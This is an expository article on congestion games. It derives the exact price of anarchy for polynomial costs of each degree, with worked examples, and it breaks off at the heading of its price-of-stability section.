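# The exact price of anarchy and price of stability of polynomial congestion games without taxes

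## Congestion games and the two measures of inefficiency, 1973 to 2004

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share facilities that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. The usual example is road traffic, where each driver picks a route, every road slows down as it fills, and drivers consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. The game theorist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973. Around 2000, computer scientists used it to study internet traffic, where no central authority assigns the routes, and asked how much a population loses when its members choose for themselves.

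Two numbers measure that loss by comparing an equilibrium, a stable outcome of selfish choice, with the lowest-cost arrangement a planner could impose. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium and the price of stability the best one. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) describes both as "thoroughly understood" for congestion games. The exact values date from 2005 and later, but they rest on definitions and a simpler theory of very large crowds that were in place by 2004.

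### Players, resources and costs

A congestion game has a finite set of players and a finite set of resources. Each player picks one strategy from a list, and each strategy is a set of resources. In a road network, for example, the resources are stretches of road, and a strategy is a set of stretches that form a route from the driver's home to work. Players can have different lists, since people live and work in different places.

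An arrangement consists of one strategy chosen by each player. The load on a resource is the number of players whose strategy includes it. Each resource has a cost function c, and at load x each of its users incurs cost c(x), regardless of who the other users are. A player's total cost is the sum of these costs over the resources in their strategy.

The social cost of an arrangement is the sum of all players' costs. A resource with load x costs each of its x players c(x), so the social cost equals the sum of x·c(x) over all resources. The optimum is the arrangement with the lowest social cost. A pure Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is an arrangement in which no player can lower their own cost by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs.

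The exact results concern cost functions that are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients:

c(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_d·x^d, with every coefficient at least 0.

These costs never fall as load rises, and d limits how fast they can grow. With d = 1 the costs are linear, with a fixed part plus a part proportional to load. Players incur only these resource costs, and no authority adds taxes or subsidies to influence their choices.

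### Why an equilibrium always exists

Selfish players might conceivably chase one another around forever, each move giving someone else a reason to move. Rosenthal ruled this out with a potential function P. For a resource with load x, add up the cost function from 1 to x; then add the results over all resources:

P = sum over resources of [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(x)].

Suppose only one player switches strategy. On each resource the player leaves, the load drops by one and the bracket loses its last term, c(x), which was the player's cost there. On each resource the player joins, the bracket gains the term c(x+1), which is the player's cost there now. The load does not change on resources that are in both the old and the new strategy. P therefore changes by exactly the change in the player's own cost.

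A finite game has finitely many arrangements, so one of them has the lowest P. That arrangement is an equilibrium, because any switch that lowered a player's cost would also lower P, which is impossible. Players who keep making improving switches, one at a time, must eventually stop, because P falls at every step and no arrangement can recur. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, points out that the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the cost functions, which may even decrease. The proof does need players of equal size, and Roughgarden's chapter includes a small network in which two players, one with twice the traffic of the other, have no equilibrium.

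### Two drivers, two roads

Suppose two drivers each choose between road A, whose cost to each user equals its load, and road B, which costs each user 2 regardless of load. If the drivers split, their costs are 1 and 2, for a social cost of 3. If they share A, each has a cost of 2, for a social cost of 4. Both arrangements are equilibria. In the split, the driver on B would still have a cost of 2 after moving to A, and when both drivers are on A, either would still have a cost of 2 after moving to B. The optimal social cost is 3, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 4/3 for the worst equilibrium and 1 for the best.

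If B's cost rises to 2.1, a driver alone on B saves 0.1 by moving to A, so the split is no longer stable and sharing A is the only equilibrium. The split is still optimal, with a total cost of 3.1, while sharing A has a total cost of 4. With only one equilibrium, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 4/3.1, about 1.29.

| Arrangement | Social cost (B = 2) | P (B = 2) | Equilibrium? | Social cost (B = 2.1) | P (B = 2.1) | Equilibrium? |
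|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 4 | 3 | yes | 4 | 3 | yes |
| One on each | 3 | 3 | yes | 3.1 | 3.1 | no |
| Both on B | 4 | 4 | no | 4.2 | 4.2 | no |

The columns for P and social cost differ only where the drivers share A, and the waste comes from that difference. When a second driver joins A, that driver's cost is 2 and P rises by 2. Social cost rises by 3, because the first driver's cost also goes from 1 to 2. Since the cost of B is 2.1, the second driver saves 0.1 by choosing A but raises the first driver's cost by 1.

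### From one game to a class of games

A ratio for a single game says little about congestion games in general, so the theory takes the worst case over a whole class, such as all games with linear costs. Gairing (2014), in *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games*, defines the price of anarchy of a class in this way, and the price of stability has a parallel definition:

- price of anarchy = supremum over all games in the class of (social cost of the worst equilibrium) / (social cost of the optimum);
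- price of stability = supremum over all games in the class of (social cost of the best equilibrium) / (social cost of the optimum).

The supremum is the smallest number that no game's ratio exceeds. It is needed instead of a maximum because ratios can come arbitrarily close to a value that no game reaches. The two roads give an example if we vary the cost b of road B. For b slightly above 2, the only equilibrium is sharing A, with ratio 4/(1+b), which approaches 4/3 as b decreases to 2. At b = 2, splitting also becomes an equilibrium, and the best ratio drops to 1. The price of stability of this class is therefore 4/3, although no game in it attains that value. The price of anarchy is also 4/3, and the game with b = 2 attains it.

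The two suprema can come from different games even when they are equal. In larger classes they usually differ, with the price of stability being smaller. They need not describe the worst and best equilibria of a single game, and their quotient need not be the spread between equilibria in any actual game. A game whose worst equilibrium is very inefficient may also have an optimal equilibrium, in which case it does not raise the price of stability.

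### Where the two measures came from

The worst-case measure came first. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum as a measure of how well a system works when its users do not cooperate. Their model differs from the one above: players can send different amounts of traffic over parallel links and choose links at random, and the social cost is the expected load on the busiest link instead of the sum of the players' costs. Suppose two players with one unit of traffic each choose between two identical links. If both toss a fair coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. They collide half the time, which makes the expected maximum load 3/2, while a planner who separates them gets 1. The ratio of 3/2 is the worst possible on two identical links for any number of players.

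In the journal version, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) recall that they first called the measure the "coordination ratio", and that "price of anarchy" entered the literature through a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou. They also explain why they chose the worst equilibrium. Computer scientists could already measure what an algorithm loses through lack of information or computing power, and this ratio was meant to measure the loss through lack of coordination. Earlier work on equilibria in networks had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which in their view assumes some implicit coordination.

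*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) gave that best-case comparison its present name; an earlier paper by some of the same researchers had used "optimistic price of anarchy". In the 2004 model, players build a network together and split the price of each link equally among its users. This is a congestion game, but it lies outside the polynomial class because the cost per user falls with load. Suppose k players all need to connect the same two points and can use a link with a price of 1 or a link with a price of k. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move, and this equilibrium costs k times the optimum. The optimum, with everyone on the cheap link, is also an equilibrium.

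The price of anarchy is a worst-case measure, which seems too harsh for such a game if someone can suggest the cheap link. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that in most networks a protocol proposes an arrangement, and each participant accepts it or defects. The designer should then look for the cheapest arrangement from which nobody will defect, and the price of stability measures the cost of that requirement. For their network-building game it is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, far below k. The price of anarchy remains the better guide where nothing mediates between the players.

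To bound the best equilibrium they turned Rosenthal's potential to a new use. Start from the optimum and let players make improving switches until they stop. P only falls along the way, so the equilibrium they reach has a potential no higher than the optimum's. Anshelevich and colleagues, in the journal version, apply this to polynomial delays. On any resource x·c(x) is at most (d+1) times c(1) + … + c(x), so the social cost of an arrangement is at most (d+1)·P. Since costs do not fall with load, P in turn never exceeds the social cost. Chaining these facts together gives

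cost of the equilibrium ≤ (d+1)·P(equilibrium) ≤ (d+1)·P(optimum) ≤ (d+1)·cost of the optimum.

The price of stability is therefore at most d + 1. For linear costs this bound is 2, which later work lowered to the exact value.

### Infinitely many tiny players

Between 1999 and 2004, researchers completely answered the same question for traffic in which each driver has a negligible effect on congestion. An example of Gairing's illustrates the move from a few players to many. A hundred cars choose between a road that takes 100 minutes and a road that takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. If all of them take the second road, everyone needs 100 minutes. If they split evenly, fifty drivers still need 100 minutes and the other fifty need only 50.

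This is the two-driver game with B = 2, except for the number of cars. With n cars and a fixed road that costs n, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. Either all n cars take the variable road, at social cost n², or one car takes the fixed road, at social cost n² − n + 1. For even n, the optimum is an even split, at social cost 3n²/4. The price of anarchy and price of stability are therefore 4/3 and 1 for two cars, and 1.333 and 1.320 for a hundred cars. Both tend to 4/3 as n grows.

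In the limit, load becomes continuous and one driver's switch changes no load. In 1952 the transport researcher John Wardrop defined an equilibrium of this model as a state in which every route in use is a lowest-cost route under the current loads (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini, 2016, *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games*). The potential P now uses the integral of c from 0 to x in place of the sum. Because costs do not fall with load, this integral is a convex function of the load, and the equilibria are exactly the points where P is lowest. By convexity, P also stays at its minimum on any mixture of two equilibria, which can happen only if every resource's cost is constant between its two loads. Each resource then has the same cost in both equilibria, and so does every trip, so all equilibria of a game have the same social cost. The price of stability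 and the price of anarchy are therefore equal for every such game, and hence for any class of them.

For linear costs their common value is 4/3, as Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*. A short proof follows the approach of Roughgarden's chapter. Write x for the load on a resource in equilibrium and y for its load in the optimum. In equilibrium all traffic is on cheapest routes, so at the current costs the optimum's routes cannot be cheaper in total:

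Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x).

With c(x) = ax + b, the term y·c(x) equals y·c(y) + a·y(x − y), and y(x − y) is at most x²/4. The right-hand side is therefore at most the optimum's cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium's cost. Subtracting that quarter from both sides shows that three quarters of the equilibrium's cost is at most the optimum's cost.

The economist Arthur Pigou had described the game that attains the bound as early as 1920. One unit of traffic chooses between a road of cost 1 and a road of cost x. Everyone takes the second road and pays 1; an even split would cost 3/4. Replacing x by x^d makes matters worse. The equilibrium still costs 1, but the optimum puts only (d+1)^(−1/d) of the traffic on the variable road and costs 1 − d·(d+1)^(−(d+1)/d). Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that no network with polynomial costs of degree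 at most d, however complicated, does worse than these two roads. The exact value is

1 / (1 − d·(d+1)^(−(d+1)/d)),

which is 4/3 for d = 1, about 1.626 for d = 2 and about 1.896 for d = 3. For large d it grows in proportion to d/ln d, so it has no ceiling if costs may be arbitrarily steep.

The theorem also limits the harm in Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Suppose two routes each consist of a stretch of cost x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and a stretch of cost 1, in opposite order. One unit of traffic splits evenly between them, at a cost of 3/2 per driver. If a zero-cost road connects the two midpoints, all drivers take the two variable stretches, and the cost per driver rises to 2, which is 4/3 of the original. With linear costs, no added road can raise the cost by a larger factor, because the old traffic pattern is still possible in the enlarged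 network, so the optimum there costs no more than the old equilibrium.

### Why players of finite size are harder

Little of this carries over when each player adds a whole unit to the load. Even the two drivers' game has equilibria of different cost, so the potential method does not bound the price of anarchy. It bounds only the cost of the equilibrium with the lowest P, and some of the others may have a much higher cost.

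The inequality behind the 4/3 proof changes too. A driver who moves to another road now raises its load, and must compare the present cost with c(x+1), not with c(x). If no player gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum, adding up all the players' comparisons gives

Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x+1).

For c(x) = x, the earlier proof needed y·x ≤ y² + x²/4, which always holds. The corresponding inequality here, y(x+1) ≤ y² + x²/4, fails at x = y = 1, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.25. The proof therefore needs larger constants, and because loads are whole numbers, calculus alone no longer finds the best ones. Two roads are also no longer enough to give the worst example. Roughgarden notes that once players carry more than a negligible share of the traffic, general networks can be worse than parallel links.

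Roughgarden and Tardos gave an example in which the equilibria of a single game differ greatly in cost. Two players travel from s to t. A direct road costs 1/ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. There are also two junctions, v and w, joined by a free road from v to w. The roads s–v and w–t cost 1/(2 + ε − x) when x players use them, which is about 1 for one player and 1/ε for two. The roads s–w and v–t always cost 1. If one player takes s–v–t and the other takes s–w–t, each has a cost just under 2. This is the optimum and also an equilibrium. In a second equilibrium, one player takes s–v–w–t and the other takes the direct road. The player on the direct road stays there because every other route shares s–v or w–t with the first player and so costs more than 1/ε. The first player has no reason to move either. As ε shrinks, the cost of this second equilibrium grows without bound, while the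 best equilibrium remains optimal.

These cost functions are not polynomials, and for polynomials of bounded degree the ratio stays finite. It is still larger than when each player is negligibly small, rising from 4/3 to 5/2 for linear costs. The price of stability now differs from the price of anarchy, and the two need different proofs. One good equilibrium in each game is enough to bound the price of stability, whereas a bound on the price of anarchy must hold for every equilibrium of every game in the class.

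## The exact price of anarchy for each degree, 2005 to 2011

*The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) and *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) independently proved that the price of anarchy for linear costs is exactly 5/2. For costs of degree d, they showed only that it grows as d^Θ(d), meaning d raised to a power between two fixed multiples of d. Sebastian Aland, Martin Gairing and three colleagues found the exact value for every degree in 2006 and published the journal version in 2011. They kept the structure of the 2005 proof and found the best possible constants for its central inequality.

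### The proof for linear costs

As before, x is the load on a resource in the equilibrium and y is its load in the optimum. If one player switches to their strategy in the optimum, their cost is at most c(x+1) on each resource in that strategy, because the load rises to x+1 on the resources they join and stays at x on those they already use. In an equilibrium, the player's current cost is at most the sum of c(x+1) over the resources in that strategy.

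Adding up over all players counts c(x+1) once for each of the y players whose optimal strategy includes the resource, which gives the condition from the previous section:

Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x+1).

The right-hand side mixes the loads of two arrangements. To separate them, look for constants μ < 1 and λ that satisfy, for every cost function c in the class and all whole numbers x and y from 0 up, the following inequality for a single resource:

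y·c(x+1) ≤ μ·x·c(x) + λ·y·c(y).

Adding this resource inequality over all resources gives

cost of the equilibrium ≤ μ·(cost of the equilibrium) + λ·(cost of the optimum),

so the ratio of the two costs is at most λ/(1−μ). Roughgarden later built a general theory, smoothness, on inequalities of this form.

For linear costs the constants are μ = 1/3 and λ = 5/3. With c(x) = x, the resource inequality becomes y(x+1) ≤ x²/3 + 5y²/3. Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side turns it into

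x² − 3xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0.

For y = 0 the left side is x², which is never negative. For y = 1 it equals (x−1)(x−2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, so never for a whole number x. For y of 2 or more, it equals (x − 3y/2)² + y(11y/4 − 3), and both terms are at least 0. For a cost function ax + b, the linear part only multiplies the inequality by a, and the constant part satisfies it because λ is greater than 1. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

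Awerbuch and colleagues reached the same inequality by different algebra, multiplied through by 3/2.

When y = 1, the proof works only if x is a whole number, because at x = 1.5 the expression (x−1)(x−2) is −1/4 and the inequality fails. If x may be any non-negative real number, the best constants are μ = (√5−1)/4 ≈ 0.309 and λ = (√5+5)/4 ≈ 1.809. In their own version of the conference paper *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use these constants for players who choose at random. The constants give a bound of (3+√5)/2 ≈ 2.618, which is also the exact price of anarchy for weighted games with linear costs.

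### Small games that reach 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias matched the upper bound with a three-player game. It has six resources, g₁, g₂, g₃, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the cost of each to a user equals its load. Player i can choose either {gᵢ, hᵢ} or {gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂}, where the indices wrap around from 3 to 1.

If all three players choose their pairs, each resource has one user and each player's cost is 2. If all three choose their triples, each g has one user and each h has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If one player then switched to their pair, they would be the second user of its g and the third user of its h, at a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. No player gains by switching, so the triples form an equilibrium with 5/2 times the cost of the pairs.

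Awerbuch and colleagues gave an example in a road network with three places, U, V and W. The roads U–V, U–W, V–W and W–V each cost their load, while the roads back to U are free. Four players want to travel, one along each of the costly roads. If all of them drive directly, each has a cost of 1. Suppose instead that everyone takes the detour through the third place:

| Player's trip | Detour | Cost of the detour | Cost after switching to the direct road |
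|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | U–W–V | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| U to W | U–V–W | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| V to W | V–U–W | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| W to V | W–U–V | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

The total is 10 instead of 4, which is again a ratio of 5/2.

In both games, every player is exactly indifferent between staying and switching, because a game can reach 5/2 only if every inequality in the proof holds with equality, including those comparing each player's cost of staying and switching. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) establishes a similar indifference for a wider class that includes games with taxes. Equality in the resource inequality also requires every resource in use to have one player in the optimum and one or two in the equilibrium. The equilibrium cost is equal to the optimal cost on resources with one player and four times the optimal cost on those with two,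 so the two kinds must carry equal weight for the average to be 5/2.

### Conditions behind the value 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias note that a ratio of 5/2 requires at least three players. For two players, the price of anarchy is exactly 2. It is also lower in symmetric games, where all players choose from the same strategies. There it is exactly (5N−2)/(2N+1) for N players, which is about 1.86 for three players and 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as N grows. Symmetry lowers the ratio because each player could switch to any player's optimal strategy, so at equilibrium N possible switches per player must be unprofitable instead of one.

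The value also depends on summing the players' costs. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that the cost of the worst-off player can grow by a factor of about √N. In one of their examples, with 91 players, one player must use ten particular resources. Each of the other 90 can use either a private set of ten resources, at a cost of 10, or just one of the first player's resources. If nine of them choose each of the first player's resources, each of those resources has ten users. The 90 players still have a cost of 10 each, so they have no reason to switch, but the first player's cost rises from 10 to 100. The sum of all costs rises only from 910 to 1,000.

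A third condition is that no coefficient of a cost function is negative. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded, even with two players, if the class includes every linear cost function that is positive and increasing on the possible loads. The three-player game above illustrates the effect if we lower each resource's cost from x to x − 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Costs are still positive for every load of 1 or more. Choosing the triples costs each player 2 + 3ε, and switching to the pair would cost 3 + 2ε, so the triples still form an equilibrium. If everyone chose the pairs, each player's cost would be only 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the ratio is 101.5.

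### What the 2005 papers left open for higher degrees

The proof works for any class of costs that do not fall with load, if suitable constants exist. For polynomials of degree d, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias set μ to 1/2 and estimated the corresponding λ. Their upper bound has the form d^(d(1−o(1))), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0 as d grows.

Their lower bound has the same form, and comes from a game with N players and N groups of N resources, each with cost x^d. In the optimum, each player has a group to themselves, at a cost of N. In the equilibrium, player i uses every resource except the one numbered i in each group, so every resource has N − 1 users and player i's cost is N·(N−1)^(d+1). Switching to a single group would cost (N−1)^(d+1) + N^d, because the player already uses all but one of its resources. This is therefore an equilibrium when (N−1)^(d+2) ≤ N^d, and the ratio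 is at least (N−1)^(d+2)/N. For d = 4 the largest suitable N is 3, which gives a lower bound of 64/3 ≈ 21.3, while the upper bound is 269.

Awerbuch and colleagues proved an upper bound of order 2^d·d^(d+1) and a lower bound of order d^(d/2). Apart from constant factors, these are about 10^14 and 10^5 for d = 10. In their lower-bound game each player uses a single link, and a link with x users costs each of them x^d. The links come in groups numbered from 0 up, and group k contains T/k! links for some large T. In the equilibrium every link in group k has k users, each of whom could also use any link in group k − 1 or in a higher group. A user who moved down to group k − 1 would join k − 1 others and have the same cost as before. In the optimum all the users of group k move down together, and group k − 1 has exactly enough links for each to have one alone. The number of links in group k falls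 like 1/k!, but the cost of each link grows so fast with k that the groups near k = d/2 already raise the ratio to order d^(d/2).

Neither team knew the exact price of anarchy even for quadratic costs. For d = 2, setting μ = 1/2 gives an upper bound of 10, while Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's best lower bound was 5/2, the value for linear costs.

### Reducing the resource inequality to one family of lines

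Aland and colleagues chose μ and λ together to minimize λ/(1−μ). Gairing's doctoral thesis, *Selfish Routing in Networks* (2006), gives the full proof. Three reductions leave x as the only variable in the resource inequality.

The first reduction is from polynomials to single powers. Both sides of the inequality are sums over the terms of c, and no coefficient is negative. If the inequality holds for c(x) = x^r for every r from 0 to d, it therefore holds for every polynomial in the class. For a single power and y ≥ 1, dividing by y^(r+1) gives

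((x+1)/y)^r − μ·(x/y)^(r+1) ≤ λ.

Next, Gairing shows that y = 1 is the worst case. Let q be x/y rounded down, so q is at most x/y. Then x is less than y(q+1), and because both are whole numbers, x + 1 is at most y(q+1). Dividing by y shows that (x+1)/y is at most q + 1. Replacing x by q and y by 1 therefore makes the first term on the left no smaller and the subtracted term no larger. So if the inequality holds for y = 1 and every x, it holds for every y. For example, if x = 5 and y = 2, then q is 2, and the left side increases from 3^r − μ·2.5^(r+1) to 3^r − μ·2^(r+1).

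An extra player matters most on a resource that only one player uses in the optimum. Suppose every resource has the same cost function, proportional to load, and the optimum puts ten players on each. The summed equilibrium condition is then Σ x² ≤ Σ 10(x+1), which limits the ratio to about 1.19, far below 5/2.

The last reduction is to the highest power. With y = 1, the left side equals

(x+1)^r · [1 − μ·x·(x/(x+1))^r].

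As r rises, the factor in front grows, and so does the bracket, because x/(x+1) is less than 1. Wherever the expression is positive, it is therefore largest for r = d. The whole problem comes down to the conditions

λ ≥ (x+1)^d − μ·x^(d+1) for x = 0, 1, 2, 3, …

For each x, the right-hand side is a straight line when we plot λ against μ, with intercept (x+1)^d and slope −x^(d+1). A pair of constants is valid if it lies on or above all of these lines.

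### Where the best constants lie

For d = 2, the lines for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 4 − μ, 9 − 8μ and 16 − 27μ. A line with a larger x is higher at μ = 0 and falls faster, so the highest line changes as μ increases. The line for x = 3 is highest for μ between 9/37 and 7/19, the line for x = 2 between 7/19 and 5/7, and the line for x = 1 between 5/7 and 1.

For any μ, the best λ lies on the highest line, and the resulting bound on the price of anarchy is

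((x+1)^d − μ·x^(d+1)) / (1−μ).

This bound rises with μ if (x+1)^d is greater than x^(d+1) and falls with μ if it is smaller. For d = 2 it rises on the line for x = 2, because 9 is greater than 8, and falls on the line for x = 3, because 16 is less than 27. The best choice is therefore the point where the two lines cross:

16 − 27μ = 9 − 8μ, so μ = 7/19 and λ = 9 − 8·(7/19) = 115/19.

The bound is (115/19)/(12/19) = 115/12 ≈ 9.583. It gets worse on either side of the crossing. At μ = 1/4 it is 12.33, and at μ = 1/2, the value Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used, it is 10.

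The same reasoning works for every degree. The lines for x and x + 1 cross at

μ = ((x+2)^d − (x+1)^d) / ((x+1)^(d+1) − x^(d+1)).

Gairing proves that this crossing moves to the left as x grows, so as μ decreases, each whole number x in turn gives the highest line. The crossing moves left because its numerator and denominator are the increases in (t+1)^d and t^(d+1) from t = x to t = x + 1, and the ratio of their rates of increase, d(t+1)^(d−1) / ((d+1)t^d), falls as t grows.

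The bound changes from falling to rising between the last x for which (x+1)^d is greater than x^(d+1) and the next whole number. The two powers are equal at x = Φ_d, the positive solution of (x+1)^d = x^(d+1), which is the golden ratio for d = 1 and about 2.148 for d = 2. Let k be Φ_d rounded down. Φ_d is never a whole number itself, because one of k and k + 1 is odd and the other even, so their powers cannot be equal. Write u for (k+2)^d − (k+1)^d, the difference between the intercepts of the lines for k and k + 1, and v for (k+1)^(d+1) − k^(d+1), the difference between their slopes. The best constants lie where these two lines cross:

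μ = u/v,

λ = (k+1)^d − μ·k^(d+1).

Dividing λ by 1 − μ gives the formula of Aland and colleagues:

price of anarchy = [v·(k+1)^d − u·k^(d+1)] / (v − u).

For d = 1, k is 1, u is 1 and v is 3, and the formula gives (6 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 5/2. For d = 2, k is 2, u is 7 and v is 19, and it gives (171 − 56)/(19 − 7) = 115/12.

### The cyclic game that attains the value

The formula is an upper bound on the price of anarchy. For every degree, Aland and colleagues gave a game that reaches it exactly, so no other proof could give a smaller bound.

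The summed equilibrium condition, Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x+1), suggests how to build a worst-case game. A resource with cost x^d that one player uses in the optimum and x players use in the equilibrium adds x^(d+1) to the left side and (x+1)^d to the right. For d = 2, a resource with load 2 adds 8 to the left and 9 to the right, which leaves a slack of 1. A resource with load 3 adds 27 and 16, an excess of 11. Higher loads raise the equilibrium cost, but resources with load 3 alone would violate the condition. Eleven units of the resource with load 2 provide just enough slack for one unit of the resource with load 3.

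The game puts this mixture on a circle. There are n players, where n is at least k + 2, and 2n resources, g₁ to gₙ and h₁ to hₙ. Each h costs x^d at load x, and each g costs a·x^d, where a is a positive number still to choose. Player i has two strategies:

- the small set {gᵢ, hᵢ};
- the large set, which contains the next k of the g-resources, gᵢ₊₁ to gᵢ₊ₖ, and the next k + 1 of the h-resources, hᵢ₊₁ to hᵢ₊ₖ₊₁.

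The numbering again wraps round. If all players choose their small sets, every resource has one user and each player's cost is a + 1. If they all choose their large sets, each g has k users, each h has k + 1, and each player's cost is

a·k^(d+1) + (k+1)^(d+1).

A player who switched alone to the small set would raise the load on gᵢ to k + 1 and on hᵢ to k + 2, and would have a cost of a·(k+1)^d + (k+2)^d. Setting the two costs equal gives

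a = ((k+1)^(d+1) − (k+2)^d) / ((k+1)^d − k^(d+1)).

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both positive because Φ_d lies between k and k + 1. With this value of a, no player gains by switching, and the ratio of the large sets' cost to the small sets' cost equals the formula above.

For d = 1, k and a are both 1, which gives the three-player game where each player's cost is 5 in equilibrium and 2 with the small sets. For d = 2, k is 2 and a is 11, and four players are enough. In the equilibrium each player uses two g-resources with load 2, which cost 11·4 = 44 each, and three h-resources with load 3, which cost 9 each, for a total of 88 + 27 = 115. Switching to the small set would also cost 11·9 + 16 = 115. If every player uses their small set, each has cost 11 + 1 = 12, so the ratio is 115/12.

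| Degree d | k | Cost of each g | Cost of each h | Player's cost in the equilibrium | Cost after switching alone | Player's cost in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | x | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 11x² | x² | 88 + 27 = 115 | 99 + 16 = 115 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 17x³ | 11x³ | 272 + 891 = 1,163 | 459 + 704 = 1,163 | 28 |

For d = 3 the formula gives a = 17/11. The table multiplies all costs by 11 to avoid fractions, which does not change the ratio.

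The upper bound also implies that the small sets are optimal, since any arrangement with a lower total cost would push the ratio above the bound. The small sets are an equilibrium too, so this game's best equilibrium is optimal even though its worst one is as bad as the theorem allows.

### The values for degrees 1 to 6

The table compares the exact values with the 2005 bounds of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, which Gairing's thesis evaluates for each degree. For d ≥ 2, the upper bounds use μ = 1/2 and the best λ for that μ. For d = 2 and 3, the lower bound is the value for linear cost functions, because the class of degree at most d includes them.

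| d | Φ_d | k | Lower bound, 2005 | Exact price of anarchy | Upper bound, 2005 | Φ_d^(d+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 2.148 | 2 | 2.5 | 9.583 | 10 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 2.630 | 2 | 2.5 | 41.54 | 47 | 47.82 |
| 4 | 3.080 | 3 | 21.33 | 267.6 | 269 | 277.0 |
| 5 | 3.506 | 3 | 42.67 | 1,514 | 2,154 | 1,858 |
| 6 | 3.915 | 3 | 85.33 | 12,345 | 15,187 | 14,099 |

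Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, list the same exact values as the untaxed baseline for their taxes.

The 2005 upper bounds, which fix μ at 1/2, were already close to the exact values for low degrees. For d = 4 the exact value is only half a percent lower, because the best μ is about 0.47. For d = 6 the best μ is about 0.81, and the bound is 23 percent too high. Most of the gap came from the lower bounds. For d = 6, the lower bound was 85, less than a hundredth of the exact value, until the cyclic game gave one that matches it.

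### How fast the value grows

The exact formula is hard to read for large d, but it lies between two simpler expressions. In the cyclic game, the g-resources cost k^(d+1) times as much at equilibrium as at the optimum, and the h-resources cost (k+1)^(d+1) times as much. The price of anarchy is a weighted average of these two factors, so it is at least k^(d+1).

For an upper limit, suppose that x could be any non-negative real number. At x = Φ_d the two powers (x+1)^d and x^(d+1) are equal, so the line for that x is λ = Φ_d^(d+1)·(1−μ), and the bound λ/(1−μ) is Φ_d^(d+1) for every point on it. Gairing shows that at μ = d·Φ_d / ((d+1)(Φ_d+1)) this line is higher than all the others. The corresponding λ is therefore large enough for all real x, and for whole numbers in particular. Together the two limits give

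(Φ_d rounded down)^(d+1) ≤ price of anarchy ≤ Φ_d^(d+1).

For d = 1, this choice gives μ = (√5−1)/4, the constant that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used for real loads. Φ_d^(d+1) is also the exact price of anarchy of weighted games.

The growth rate of the price of anarchy depends on Φ_d. Taking logarithms in (x+1)^d = x^(d+1) gives d·ln(1 + 1/x) = ln x. For large x, ln(1 + 1/x) is close to 1/x, so x·ln x is close to d, and x grows like d/ln d. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) gives the same growth rate for Φ_d. The price of anarchy therefore grows roughly like (d/ln d)^(d+1). This agrees with the 2005 form d^(d(1−o(1))) and shows that the exponent in the lower bound of Awerbuch and colleagues was about half the true one.

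The approximation of Φ_d by d/ln d is poor for moderate degrees. For d = 10, d/ln d is about 4.3 while Φ_d is 5.427, and their eleventh powers differ by a factor of more than 10. The exact price of anarchy for d = 10 is 88,562,706.

For cubic costs the price of anarchy is 41.54, compared with about 1.9 when each player has a negligible effect on congestion. The difference comes from the extra unit of load that a switching player adds. A player who joins k users on a resource with cost x^d has a cost of (k+1)^d, but would have a cost of only 1 if alone on it. The larger d is, the more users it takes before their combined cost, k^(d+1), exceeds the newcomer's cost of (k+1)^d.

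The exact values grow unevenly. From one degree to the next, they increase by factors of about 3.8, 4.3, 6.4, 5.7 and 8.2, while Φ_d^(d+1) increases by factors that rise steadily from 3.8 to 7.6. The worst load for a resource would be Φ_d if loads could be fractional, but they are whole numbers, so the cyclic game has to mix loads of k and k + 1. For d = 4, Φ_d is 3.080, so a load of 3 is close to the worst, and the exact value is 97 percent of Φ_d^(d+1). For d = 5, Φ_d is 3.506, about halfway between two whole numbers, and the exact value is only 81 percent of Φ_d^(d+1).

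## The exact price of stability for each degree, 2005 to 2016

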